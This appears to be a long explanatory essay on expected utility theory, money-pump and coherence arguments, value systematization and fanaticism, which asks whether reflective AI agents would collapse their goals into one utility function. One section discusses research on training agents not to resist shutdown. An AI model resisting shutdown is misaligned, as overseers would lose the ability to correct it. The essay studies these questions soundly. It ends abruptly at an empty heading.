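# People who try to become expected-utility maximizers, and what they show about reflective AI agents

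## What it means for a person to maximize expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Economists and philosophers mostly use it to describe an idealized chooser, but since about 2009 thousands of people have used some part of it to make their own decisions. They have estimated what each option would bring and how likely that was, and on that basis decided how much money to give away, which career to enter and occasionally what to care about. They have not all followed the same part, so it helps to separate the parts before looking at what happened to these people.

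### Utility and the four axioms

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and the numbers record how strongly an agent prefers them. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For an act A with possible outcomes o:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Staying dry with an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees a utility of 5, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes rank in the same order, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving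 it yields an expected 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Maximizing expected utility therefore requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, as well as how the outcomes rank.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to work out those distances from a person's preferences between gambles. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she no longer minds which she gets. If she stops minding when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale, so its utility is 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer.

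This works only if her preferences are coherent, and von Neumann and Morgenstern identified four conditions, the axioms of expected utility, that guarantee it. Completeness requires that, for any two options, she prefers one or rates them equally good. Transitivity requires that if she rates C at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A, then she rates C at least as good as A. Continuity requires that if she ranks B between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Independence requires that if she rates B at least as good as A, she keeps that ranking when each is mixed with the same chance of the same third outcome. Their theorem, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists relative to which the person "can be represented as maximising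 expected utility". The theorem places no condition on her thought process.

All of the axioms can be disputed. Completeness requires a person to be able to rank teaching two more people to read against letting two more people reach the age of sixty, and it is not obvious that anyone must be able to do this. Many people feel that $10 is not worth any chance of death, however small. That preference would violate continuity, but the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Many people violate independence when they choose between lotteries in two related pairs devised by the economist Maurice Allais. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable to a person with circular preferences but together leave her poorer.

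### Why an expected-utility maximizer can refuse a good bet

Expected value is the same weighted average, taken over a quantity such as money or lives saved without applying a utility function to it. A risk-neutral person ranks gambles by expected value alone, and so is indifferent between a sure $50 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. A person can maximize expected utility without being risk-neutral.

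Suppose a person has $10,000 and her utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth, so that every doubling is worth the same to her. She is offered a coin toss that gains her $6,000 on heads and loses her $5,000 on tails, for an expected gain of $500. Her expected utility is half of ln 16,000 plus half of ln 5,000, about 9.10, if she accepts, and ln 10,000, about 9.21, if she declines, so she declines. If she were already committed to the toss, paying anything up to about $1,056 to get out of it would raise her expected utility. At a tenth of the stakes, a gain of $600 or a loss of $500, she accepts. Logarithmic utility makes her cautious about bets that are large relative to her wealth and nearly risk-neutral about small ones.

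Daniel Bernoulli had the idea in 1738. He considered a lottery ticket that cost 9,000 ducats and had an even chance of paying 20,000 or nothing, and judged that a rich man could sensibly buy it but a pauper could not. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, the ticket is worth buying for anyone who owns more than 49,500 ducats.

Lives are a harder case than ducats. In *Feeling Moral*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the forum LessWrong, asks readers to choose between saving 400 people for certain and a 90 per cent chance of saving 500. He calls the popular choice of the sure 400 foolish, because the gamble saves 450 in expectation. His conclusion depends on a premise he mentions in passing, that lives saved do not diminish in marginal utility. Someone whose utility was the logarithm of one plus the number of lives saved would take the sure 400 (5.99 against 5.59) and break none of the four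 axioms. One can reasonably find that utility function callous, since it values the five-hundredth life far less than the first, but this moral objection does not make the choice inconsistent.

Yudkowsky makes a similar slip later in the essay. He holds that anyone who gives a hiccup any negative value must, to be coherent, accept that enough hiccups would outweigh one person's gruesome death. That follows if each additional hiccup counts about as much as the last, but the axioms don't require this.

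In *Expected value*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd prefers an even chance of saving 100 lives to a certainty of saving 10. But he warns against risk neutrality about money, because the second ten billion dollars is much harder to spend well than the first million. He guesses that money has roughly logarithmic returns for a cause as a whole.

### Consistency, calculation and a single goal

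A person who resolves to maximize expected utility may mean any of three different things. She may want her preferences to fit the axioms. She may want to make a habit of writing down probabilities and values and multiplying them. Or she may want one goal, such as reducing suffering, to override everything else in her life.

A person can have consistent preferences, calculate expected utilities, or devote themselves to a single goal without necessarily doing the others. A shopkeeper who has never heard of probability theory can have perfectly consistent preferences. A donor can fill in a spreadsheet for every charity and still reverse her ranking when someone words the question differently. A parent can live for one sick child without ever estimating anything. Consistent preferences can also be about anything. Yudkowsky and alexei's *Expected utility agent* gives "selfishness, altruism, or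 paperclips" as examples of what a utility function might reflect.

Consistency is an even weaker demand than it looks. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out, any history of behaviour fits some utility function, namely one that ranks that history above all others. Someone who refuses a bet on Tuesday and takes it on Wednesday has contradicted herself only if the day makes no difference to her. The axioms constrain a person only once she has settled which outcomes she regards as the same.

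The habit of calculating raises the further question of whether expected utility is a standard for judging which choice was best or a procedure a person follows to make up her mind. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used this distinction to defend the moral theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Critics had complained that nobody could apply the theory in practice, and Bales replied that they had mistaken an account of what makes acts right for a method of deciding. The textbook chapter *Types of Utilitarianism* illustrates the distinction with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's example of a golfer. The laws of physics govern the flight of the ball, but the golfer does not do the physics before a shot. Nor would it make sense to pick a breakfast cereal by tracing all the consequences of each brand. According to the chapter, nobody is known to have defended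 calculating one's way through every decision.

Advocates of expected utility largely agree. Yudkowsky, in *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* (2009), describes rational agents as maximizing the expectation of a coherent utility function, but concedes that the full mathematics is intractable for most real problems: "No one can actually calculate and obey the math". Todd likewise describes expected value as a theoretical ideal, and reports that little of 80,000 Hours' work involves explicitly estimating the impact of careers.

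A person who stops calculating expected utility has not necessarily stopped trying to maximize it, since she may have concluded that habits and rules of thumb do that better. This makes it harder to interpret anyone's life as evidence.

### Three goals and one year

Goal aggregation means combining several goals into one utility function with fixed rates of exchange between them. For example, suppose a teacher with a year's leave values her family, her painting and helping strangers. She gives 5 points to each month with her family, 3 to each painting she finishes and 2 to every ten patients she helps treat at a clinic abroad. She can choose from three plans.

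| Plan | Months with family (5 each) | Paintings (3 each) | Patients treated (2 per ten) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year at home | 12 | 2 | 0 | 66 |
| Artists' residency | 4 | 12 | 0 | 56 |
| Clinic abroad | 0 | 0 | 80 | 16 |

She stays at home, but the weights also determine choices beyond this year. They make a month with her family worth as much as treating 25 patients. If the clinic asks for a month of her next summer, she has to go if she could help treat 30 people and refuse if she could help only 20. The weights also fix her attitude to risk. The residency's utility lies four fifths of the way from that of the clinic year to that of the year at home, so she must be indifferent between a guaranteed place at the residency and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of the year at home and a 20 per cent chance of the clinic.

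Now suppose the clinic buys better equipment, and a year there means 400 patients. Its total rises to 80, so she has to leave home every year the offer stands. At 2,000 patients, the clinic's total is 400, compared with 66 for staying home. Family and painting are still in her utility function with the weights she gave them, but they no longer affect what she does. An observer would find it hard to tell her apart from someone with a single overriding goal.

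The axioms do not require this of her. She could let each further patient count for a little less, just as each further dollar adds less when utility is logarithmic in money, or let a painting count for more in a year when her family is well. The rate at which she traded one good for another would then depend on how much of each she already had. But her utility function would still settle every trade, so she could not leave any undecided.

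People disagree about whether a person ought to accept that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an ascetic monk with a happy libertine and suggests that there may be no good answer as to whose life contains more good, yet assigning utilities forces one. On the other side, Yudkowsky tells of a government agency that rejected a cost-effectiveness report because one could not put a dollar value on human life, and then decided against the life-saving measure the report had recommended. The agency still had to choose, even though it had refused to name a dollar value. This is a strong argument about single decisions but a weaker one for holding to a fixed trade-off across a whole life, because the teacher can choose this summer without having decided what she would do at 2,000 patients.

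### The two movements

Yudkowsky opened LessWrong in February 2009, and the rationalist community gathered around it. The community has no pledge, but *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* asks readers to train themselves to learn their own flaws, overcome their biases and stop deceiving themselves. In 2012 Julia Galef, Anna Salamon and two others founded the Center for Applied Rationality in Berkeley, California, to teach such skills in workshops.

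Effective altruism developed in Oxford over the same years. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009, whose members promise at least a tenth of their income to the charities they believe do the most good. 80,000 Hours followed in 2011, and in December of that year seventeen people voted to name the umbrella body for both groups the Centre for Effective Altruism. The two movements overlapped from the start. Jeff Kaufman notes in *A Name for a Movement?* that Yudkowsky had used the phrase "effective altruist" in a 2007 blog post.

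Effective altruism demands less of people than its reputation suggests. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill 2019) defines it as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and then acting on the findings. Under this definition, a person maximizes only with the resources she has set aside for doing good, and she decides how much to set aside. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent did not want the definition to require sacrifice.

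These texts recommend explicit calculation, but within limits. The most forceful call for it is Yudkowsky's slogan "shut up and multiply", from *Feeling Moral*, where he compares a $700,000 fundraiser for one bone marrow transplant with mosquito nets that would prevent some 200 children's deaths for the same money. LessWrong's own reference entry, *Shut Up and Multiply*, is milder, reserving the slogan for cases where intuition has probably gone wrong and advising the inexperienced to do the calculation and then follow their intuition. 80,000 Hours recommends explicit estimates for tasks such as comparing two global health programmes, but considers it generally a mistake to maximize expected value at the expense of everything else, including loyalty to friends and family. A member who came to live for one goal was going beyond this advice. Still, one can see how it might happen, because in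 the same passage as the transplant, Yudkowsky asks whether to spend $50 on a console game or give it to charity, and the same comparison can be made for any purchase.

### The question about AI agents

Many writers on AI safety have used expected utility to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay critical of the practice, summarizes the usual argument. According to this argument, an agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue strategies that are worse, by its own standards, than others available to it, and since sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not do that, they will be representable as maximizing expected utility. Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that these agents will have consistent preferences. It does not show whether an AI agent that starts with several goals and reflects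 on them would combine them into one utility function with fixed exchange rates, as the teacher did.

Humans are the only agents with a long record of reflecting on their own goals, but most people are poor evidence on this question because they have never encountered the axioms. Their inconsistencies tell us little about what reflection would do to them. Decision theorists, effective altruists and rationalists have encountered the arguments, and many accepted them and spent years trying to live by them, among friends who were trying too. If reflection pushes agents strongly towards a single utility function, the effect should be easiest to find in these people. However, they chose to join these groups, presumably because the idea already appealed to them, so those who end up measuring everything on a single scale may have leaned that way from the start. It is harder to explain why someone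 would try hard to do this and still keep several goals.

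## The argument that reflection leads to a single utility function

The teacher with a year's leave could rank her plans because she had written down her weights first. Suppose she had instead compared the plans two at a time, with a different goal in mind each time. Thinking of her family, she prefers the year at home to the residency. Thinking of her painting, she prefers the residency to the clinic. Thinking of the patients, she prefers the clinic to the year at home. Her preferences are now circular. A well-known argument holds that reflection would lead her to correct this, and that anyone who removed every fault of this kind would end up with a single utility function.

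### How a money pump works

Suppose each change of plan carries a $100 fee, and she will pay it to get a year she prefers. She starts with a place at the residency. A broker offers her the year at home instead, and she pays $100 to switch. He then offers the clinic, and she pays again. Finally he offers the residency, and she pays a third time. She ends up with her original place and $300 less, although she preferred each new plan to the one she gave up. Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy because keeping her place and her money would have been better in one respect she cares about and worse in none.

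A teacher who looks ahead can escape this broker. Suppose the trading ends the first time she refuses. She knows she would swap the clinic place for the residency, so accepting the second offer would return her to the residency with three fees paid. She would rather stay at home, so she refuses. She has paid one fee for a plan she prefers to her original one, so by her own standards she has lost nothing.

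In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson therefore sets a stricter test for money pumps. The pump must lead an otherwise rational agent who violates the axiom to pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew the whole decision problem in advance. He argues that compelling pumps exist for completeness, transitivity and independence, but his case for continuity is weaker. Someone who violates continuity might pay a penny to escape a one-in-ten chance of some outcome, and the same penny to escape a one-in-a-million chance or any smaller one. This is strange, but she gets a little safety for every penny, so she never suffers a sure loss.

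Transitivity is also harder to defend than the teacher's case suggests. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic pump works only against cycles of strict preference. It cannot exploit a person who prefers A to B but is indifferent between B and C and between C and A. To cover such cases, Gustafsson had to replace the three options with three lotteries and add a principle about choice under uncertainty.

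### Yudkowsky's version

Yudkowsky states the argument most fully in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction for people who wonder why anyone should care about utility functions. He applies the same reasoning to independence, using a version of Allais's gambles. In the first pair, a person chooses between a certain $1 million and a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. In the second, she chooses between a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of $5 million. Most people take the sure million in the first pair and the 45 per cent chance in the second. But the second pair is the same as the first with a coin toss beforehand, where heads means she gets nothing.

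Imagine a switch with two positions, A for the sure million and B for the gamble on five, that starts at A. Before the toss she faces the second pair, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. The coin comes up tails. She now faces the first pair, so she pays another penny to move it back. She would have done better to leave the switch alone, even if the coin had come up heads, since she would still have spent the first penny. Yudkowsky advises her to ask whether a further $4 million would improve her life by at least a ninth as much as the first million did. If so, she should gamble in both pairs, and if not, in neither.

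The part of his essay most relevant to people with several goals is about exchange rates. A hospital administrator, Robert, has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as he can. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives, while a liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one. If Robert paid for the transplant but not the machine, he could save more lives by moving the money. Once no such improvement remains, his choices look like those of someone with a cut-off price, perhaps $500,000 a life, even if he would be ashamed to name one. The same holds for goods with no common currency. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples for nothing, however much she likes oranges.

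Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that the argument does not settle whose lives Robert should count for more, and does not introduce a separate thing called utility that Robert ought to pursue instead of what he already wanted. Yudkowsky also concedes that his demonstrations are not proofs, and refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he says he cannot reduce to a simple example. He bases his case on the number of results that point to the same structure, and on the lack of anything comparable for rival theories of choice.

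The argument is also limited because Robert's cut-off price depends on his budget. If his funds doubled, he would work further down his list and the price would rise, although he cared about the same things. So the argument shows that he should not trade lives for money at two different rates within one budget, but not that he should keep the same rate when his budget changes.

The general argument combines these pumps with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If breaking any of the four axioms exposes an agent to dominated strategies, an agent that is guaranteed never to follow one must satisfy all four. The theorem then implies that its preferences fit some utility function. For the teacher, this means every combination of months, paintings and patients has a place on one scale.

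### Adding up the goals of one person

Going from a single scale to a weighted sum relies on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. He was asking how the welfare of a society depends on the welfare of its members, but the mathematics also applies to one person with several goals.

The theorem has three conditions. Each goal, taken alone, ranks all lotteries in a way that satisfies the axioms, so it has its own utility function, u₁, u₂ and so on. The person's overall preference also satisfies the axioms, which gives her an overall utility function U. Finally, whatever is at least as good for every goal is at least as good overall. It follows that

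U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + a constant,

with no negative weights. The reason is fairly simple. If two lotteries score the same on every goal, the third condition makes them equally good overall, so U can depend only on the list of scores. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages their scores on each goal, and because U is an expected utility, it averages U as well. A function that respects averages in this way has to be a weighted sum plus a constant.

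The theorem rules out preferring a coin toss between two plans to either plan on its own. Suppose two of the teacher's goals are family and painting, and that the year at home scores 1 for family and 0 for painting, while the residency scores 0 and 1. The weighted sum is then w₁ for home, w₂ for the residency, and the average of the two for a fair coin toss between them. She might prefer the toss to either plan because it gives both parts of her life a fair chance, but no weights can reproduce that preference, since an average cannot exceed both of the numbers being averaged. The preference also violates independence, which implies that if home is at least as good as the residency, replacing a certain year at home with a coin toss between the two cannot be an improvement.

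She can also reject the weighted sum without breaking any of the four axioms. Suppose a third plan, half the year at home and half at the residency, scores 0.5 on each goal for certain. It has the same expected score on each goal as the coin toss, so Harsanyi's conditions require her to be indifferent between them. Yet she may prefer the split year because it leaves neither goal with nothing. If her overall utility is the product of the two scores, the split year is worth 0.25, and the toss is worth zero however it lands. She is then still an expected-utility maximizer and violates only the third condition. But if the prizes in the toss rose from 1 to 1.1, she would still turn it down, even though its expected score on each goal would be 0.55, against 0.5 for the split year. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether she should judge each goal by its expected score before the toss or its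 actual score afterward, which the axioms do not settle.

The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. As Johannes Treutlein notes in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a utility function has no natural unit, so giving every goal equal weight means nothing until someone chooses a common scale for the functions. One method sets each goal's worst available option at 0 and its best at 1. If the teacher's utility for each goal is proportional to the number of months, paintings or patients, the residency then scores 1.33 in total, the year at home 1.17 and the clinic 1. The clinic comes last whether it treats 80 patients or 2,000. Her original weighted sum of the same three goals, with 2 points for every ten patients, gave the larger clinic a score several times higher than any other option's.

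### Value systematization

The arguments so far apply to a person's choices and leave her goals unchanged. Richard Ngo, a researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, describes a change in the goals themselves. In *Value systematization*, he defines the process as learning to represent one's previous values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares it to the history of science, in which Newtonian mechanics became a special case of general relativity. The pull towards simpler values competes with what Ngo calls conservatism, the wish to keep one's existing values and goals, much as simplicity in science competes with the need to fit the data.

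His clearest human example is utilitarianism. He writes that utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about maximizing welfare, a goal that covers many of those intuitions and gives clear answers where they gave none. But utilitarians have to accept conclusions that others find repugnant, so the view attracts people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. In his milder examples, people extend concern for those around them to a much wider circle, combine separate worries about damage to nature into an identity as an environmentalist, or turn a childhood wish to win games into a desire for large achievements. Existing values can weaken in the process. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying when it is useful.

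This goes further than the money pump argument, because a utility function can contain any number of separate goals, whereas systematization reduces their number. Ngo also describes the opposite process, value concretization, in which someone who began by caring about doing good in general comes to care mainly about particular causes. He thinks the urge to systematize is strong in morality and weak elsewhere, since people rarely try to unify their tastes in food, and he warns against reading too much into the moral cases. He calls the whole idea very speculative.

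A commenter on *Value systematization* asks why a mind would systematize its values at all. If someone values three things for their own sake and finds a simple principle that generates all three, she has a useful shortcut. But she has no reason to care about the principle instead, and should check from time to time that it still serves the things she values. Ngo replies that the original values are often too vague to preserve. For example, someone may think it is right to divert a runaway trolley with a lever and wrong to push a person in front of it, but also that it doesn't matter whether one acts by lever or by hand. She has no settled view to protect, so she has to work out what she thinks, and doing so is systematization. Another commenter answers that she could also add an exception for the awkward case, as chess players do when they learn where their first principles fail. That seems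 right to a point. Conflict between values does force a person to decide something, but she can decide to keep a long list of exceptions.

Readers of the essay have proposed less flattering explanations of why people simplify their morality. One is that explicit reasoning requires people to put their values into words, and they can handle only a few short statements at a time. Another is that moral philosophers may gain status by offering simple theories that match many intuitions. A third is that people in ordinary life compete to show that they hold the values their community approves of, which is easier when those values are short and easy to recognize. Finally, people may carry over a taste for simplicity from science, where it works well, to morality, where it may not. The first and last explanations attribute simplification to how people think, but the other two depend on an audience,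 so if they are right, simplification should be strongest in communities that reward it and should weaken in people who leave.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the step from avoiding sure losses to maximizing expected utility. It compares the results that writers on AI safety cite with what those writers claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Savage's theorem and the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem show that preferences satisfying certain axioms fit a utility function, but none of them is about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain only a person's degrees of belief. Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky relies on, concerns dominated policies but assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

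Money-pump arguments are meant to supply the missing step. Thornley replies that they need assumptions of their own, and that the one used to argue for completeness is doubtful. His case depends on the difference between indifference and what he calls a preferential gap. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either one if a dollar is added to it. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. She then has a preferential gap, because if she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg.

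The pump against her first lets her take the egg or pass it up for a second choice, between the album and the egg minus a dollar. She has no preference between the egg and the album, so she may pass. She also has none between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so she may then take the egg minus a dollar, which is strictly worse than the egg she passed up. But her preferences never compel her to do this. She can avoid it with a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down, so if she passes up the egg, she takes the album. Thornley shows that if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, this policy protects her from every pump against completeness and never requires her to act against a preference. Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't work against her either.

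The usual objection is that the policy gradually completes her preferences. Each option she turns down rules out others later, and after enough choices she may behave like someone who always had a full ranking. This is a fair point about her behaviour, but the ranking she arrives at depends on the order of the offers. If she had been offered the album first, she might have ended up acting on the opposite ranking of the two. She also doesn't need to settle choices she never faces.

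*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024, revised May 2026) proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that they will not resist being shut down. As Thornley and colleagues note, an agent with no preference between a short course and a long one has incomplete preferences, which no utility function can represent. If the training works, an agent can be capable without ranking all outcomes on a single scale.

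### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Another criticism is that, even if the theorem is true, an agent that maximizes a utility function may not be pursuing a goal in the ordinary sense. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues this in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. He points out that any behaviour, even that of a creature twitching on the ground, can be described as maximizing some utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* spells out his other premise, that not all behaviour is directed at a goal.

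This also affects the money pump. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home ends up where she started with less money, but nobody thinks she made a mistake, because she wanted the trip. The teacher could say the same of her three fees if she had enjoyed changing her mind. A commenter on the LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings* concludes that an agent content to keep trading in a circle forever may simply like that course of events. The pump works only against someone who cares only about the state she is in, not how she got there.

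Defenders have tried to supply the missing restriction. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, from 2024, derives a substantive result by assigning value only to the final state. It acknowledges that the proof depends on this choice and fails if the agent is unsure what state it is in, as people always are. A defence that circulated in 2026 holds that training should remove any preference for going round in circles, because a developer who grades an AI system on results will penalize that behaviour. Critics answer that this defence adds the premise that the agent cares about outcomes, which the theorem does not supply. Nobody grades a person's life so directly, though shortages of money and time also discourage going round in circles to some extent.

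*Revealed Rationality* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, describes penalties that fall to zero whenever some objective would explain a model's choices. These penalties have the same limitation by design, since coherence does not restrict which objective that is, so the paper recommends them only as a complement to other tests. They can detect a fault because the tester has decided beforehand what counts as the same option.

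### Whether an incoherent person has reason to change

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that Shah's point is about what is logically possible, but the question is which behaviour is likely. An observer may be able to invent a utility function for the twitching creature, but the creature's actual preferences may still conflict. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while in the other car one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both couples look the same from the street, but only the second has a reason to change something.

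Her other example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes it paid extra for. If it wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to make its valuations consistent. Grace expects such changes to be small. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to adopt a strange new goal. She also says that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward consistency is, and that it evidently hasn't been strong enough to make humans coherent.

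The pressure to become consistent may often be weak. A money pump requires someone who knows the victim's preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the goods in question. Swindlers more often rely on lies, which work just as well on people with consistent preferences. Calculation also takes effort that could go elsewhere. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when every director is consistent. With three directors and three plans, for example, each plan can lose to another by two votes to one. Boards continue to vote even though companies face fierce competition. The pressure should therefore be greatest where a person faces the same trade repeatedly and the losses are large enough to notice.

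Grace also raises a more basic doubt about whether a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to become coherent. Suppose a man considers an apple an even trade for $1 and also for $2. He sells an apple for $1, buys it back for $2, and ends up a dollar poorer. His preferences imply that losing the dollar is bad, but also that it is neutral, because he considered both trades even. They seem to give him no more reason to become more consistent than to become less so.

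The best answer available is that people hold some preferences more firmly than others. Most are more certain that they want to keep a dollar rather than lose it for nothing than they are of what an apple is worth, so they can use the firm preference to correct the loose one. This works for apples but less well for the teacher, because each of her three comparisons expresses something she cares about. She can break her circle by reversing any one of them, and the money pump gives her a reason to do so, but it doesn't help her choose which. If she reverses her preference for home over the residency, the residency ranks first. If she reverses her preference for the residency over the clinic, the clinic ranks first, and if she reverses her preference for the clinic over home, home ranks first.

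### What each side predicts about people who reflect

If the original argument is right, people who study the axioms should change their choices when they notice they have broken one. They should trade money, time and other people's welfare at rates that don't depend on how the question is worded. Those who also accept Harsanyi's third condition should not prefer a compromise that gives every goal a share over a coin toss that offers each goal as much in expectation. On Ngo's account, people who prize simplicity would change a lot and everyone else a little, with more change in their morals than in their tastes or friendships. Grace would expect most people to end up near where they started, with steadier trade-offs and less inner conflict.

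Shah's point affects what can count as evidence, because an observer can always invent a utility function that fits a person's life after the fact. Records of what people said they were choosing between are therefore better evidence than records of their choices alone. Shah's point doesn't predict what reflective people will value.

Thornley's analysis differs most clearly from the original argument on comparisons that a person declines to make. If reflection leads to a single utility function, someone who says she cannot rank her children's happiness against the lives of strangers should be able to say, after years of thought, how much of one she would give up for the other. If Thornley is right, she can learn to stop wasting money and effort, understand every argument for completeness, and still be unable to say.

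## Fanaticism: what philosophers conclude when expected value is followed to extremes

Suppose a person manages to put everything she cares about on a single scale with no upper limit, and ranks gambles by expected value. She will sometimes give up a large, certain good for a tiny chance of a far larger one, even though she will almost surely end up with nothing. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it as the claim that for any finite value v and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is a finite value V large enough that getting V with that probability is better than getting v for certain. Most people find this absurd, but the theories of risk that avoid it also have odd consequences.

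### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back 2,000 times the money in it. Pascal declines because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to pay such a large sum than a small one. The mugger then says that he has magical powers and can give Pascal extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will keep his word, at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion. The offer therefore has an expected value of 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

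Pascal could have turned the mugger down by doubting his promises of happy days as much as his promises of money. If he thought the mugger was at most a tenth as likely to keep a promise ten times as large, raising the offer would never make it more attractive. That may be a good response to muggers, but it doesn't help with a gamble whose odds he knows.

His other weakness is his utility function, which counts every happy day the same and has no limit. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10 quadrillion. The gamble saves 10,000 lives in expectation, so if her utility is the number of lives saved, she takes it. If her utility is the natural logarithm of one plus the number of lives saved, the certain option is worth 6.9 and the gamble almost nothing, so she declines. But logarithms also grow without limit, so she would still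 accept the gamble if it could save enough lives, although that number would have about three trillion digits. Now suppose her utility for saving n lives is n/(n + 1,000,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Saving 1,000 lives is then worth about 0.001, while a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number of lives is worth less than a trillionth, so she declines however large the prize.

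In all three cases, the donor maximizes expected utility, and her choices between gambles of this kind satisfy all four axioms. Consistency alone therefore does not require fanaticism, which comes from choosing a utility function with no upper limit.

### Fifty thousand trades

Limiting utility has a drawback, but so does every other way to avoid fanaticism. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show this with a story about a person on her deathbed. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he keeps offering trades. Each one multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so after n trades she has a 0.999ⁿ chance of 10ⁿ years.

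| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 followed by 100 zeros | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 1 followed by 10,000 zeros | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | About 1 in 5 billion trillion |

Each trade looks excellent because it multiplies her expected years of life by 9.99. But after 50,000 trades, she has exchanged a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. The founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX said he would accept a double-or-nothing bet repeated many times, which has much the same structure.

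If she refuses one of the trades, then there is some ticket that she would not exchange for one 0.1 per cent less likely to work, however many more years the new one offered. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. If she accepts every trade and stands by the result, they call her reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical. Her only other option is to approve of each trade and still rank the last ticket below the first, which violates transitivity. She would then pay the devil a fee to get the first ticket back, and make all 50,000 trades again.

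The argument does not depend on the particular numbers, or on the good being years of life. If a theory is not timid, then for any slight cut in the probability of a payoff, some increase in the payoff's size makes up for the cut. A finite number of slight cuts can lower the probability from certainty to any level above zero. If each gamble is better than the one before, and the ranking is transitive, then the last gamble is better than the certain payoff at the start, so the theory is reckless.

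This proof does not assume expected utility theory, so rival theories face the same choice. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, for example, allows a cautious person to shrink the probabilities of good outcomes before multiplying them by utilities. If that person shrinks a one-in-a-million chance to one in a trillion, multiplying the prize's utility by a million restores the gamble's original value. Such caution does not prevent fanaticism unless utility also has a limit.

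### What fanaticism costs

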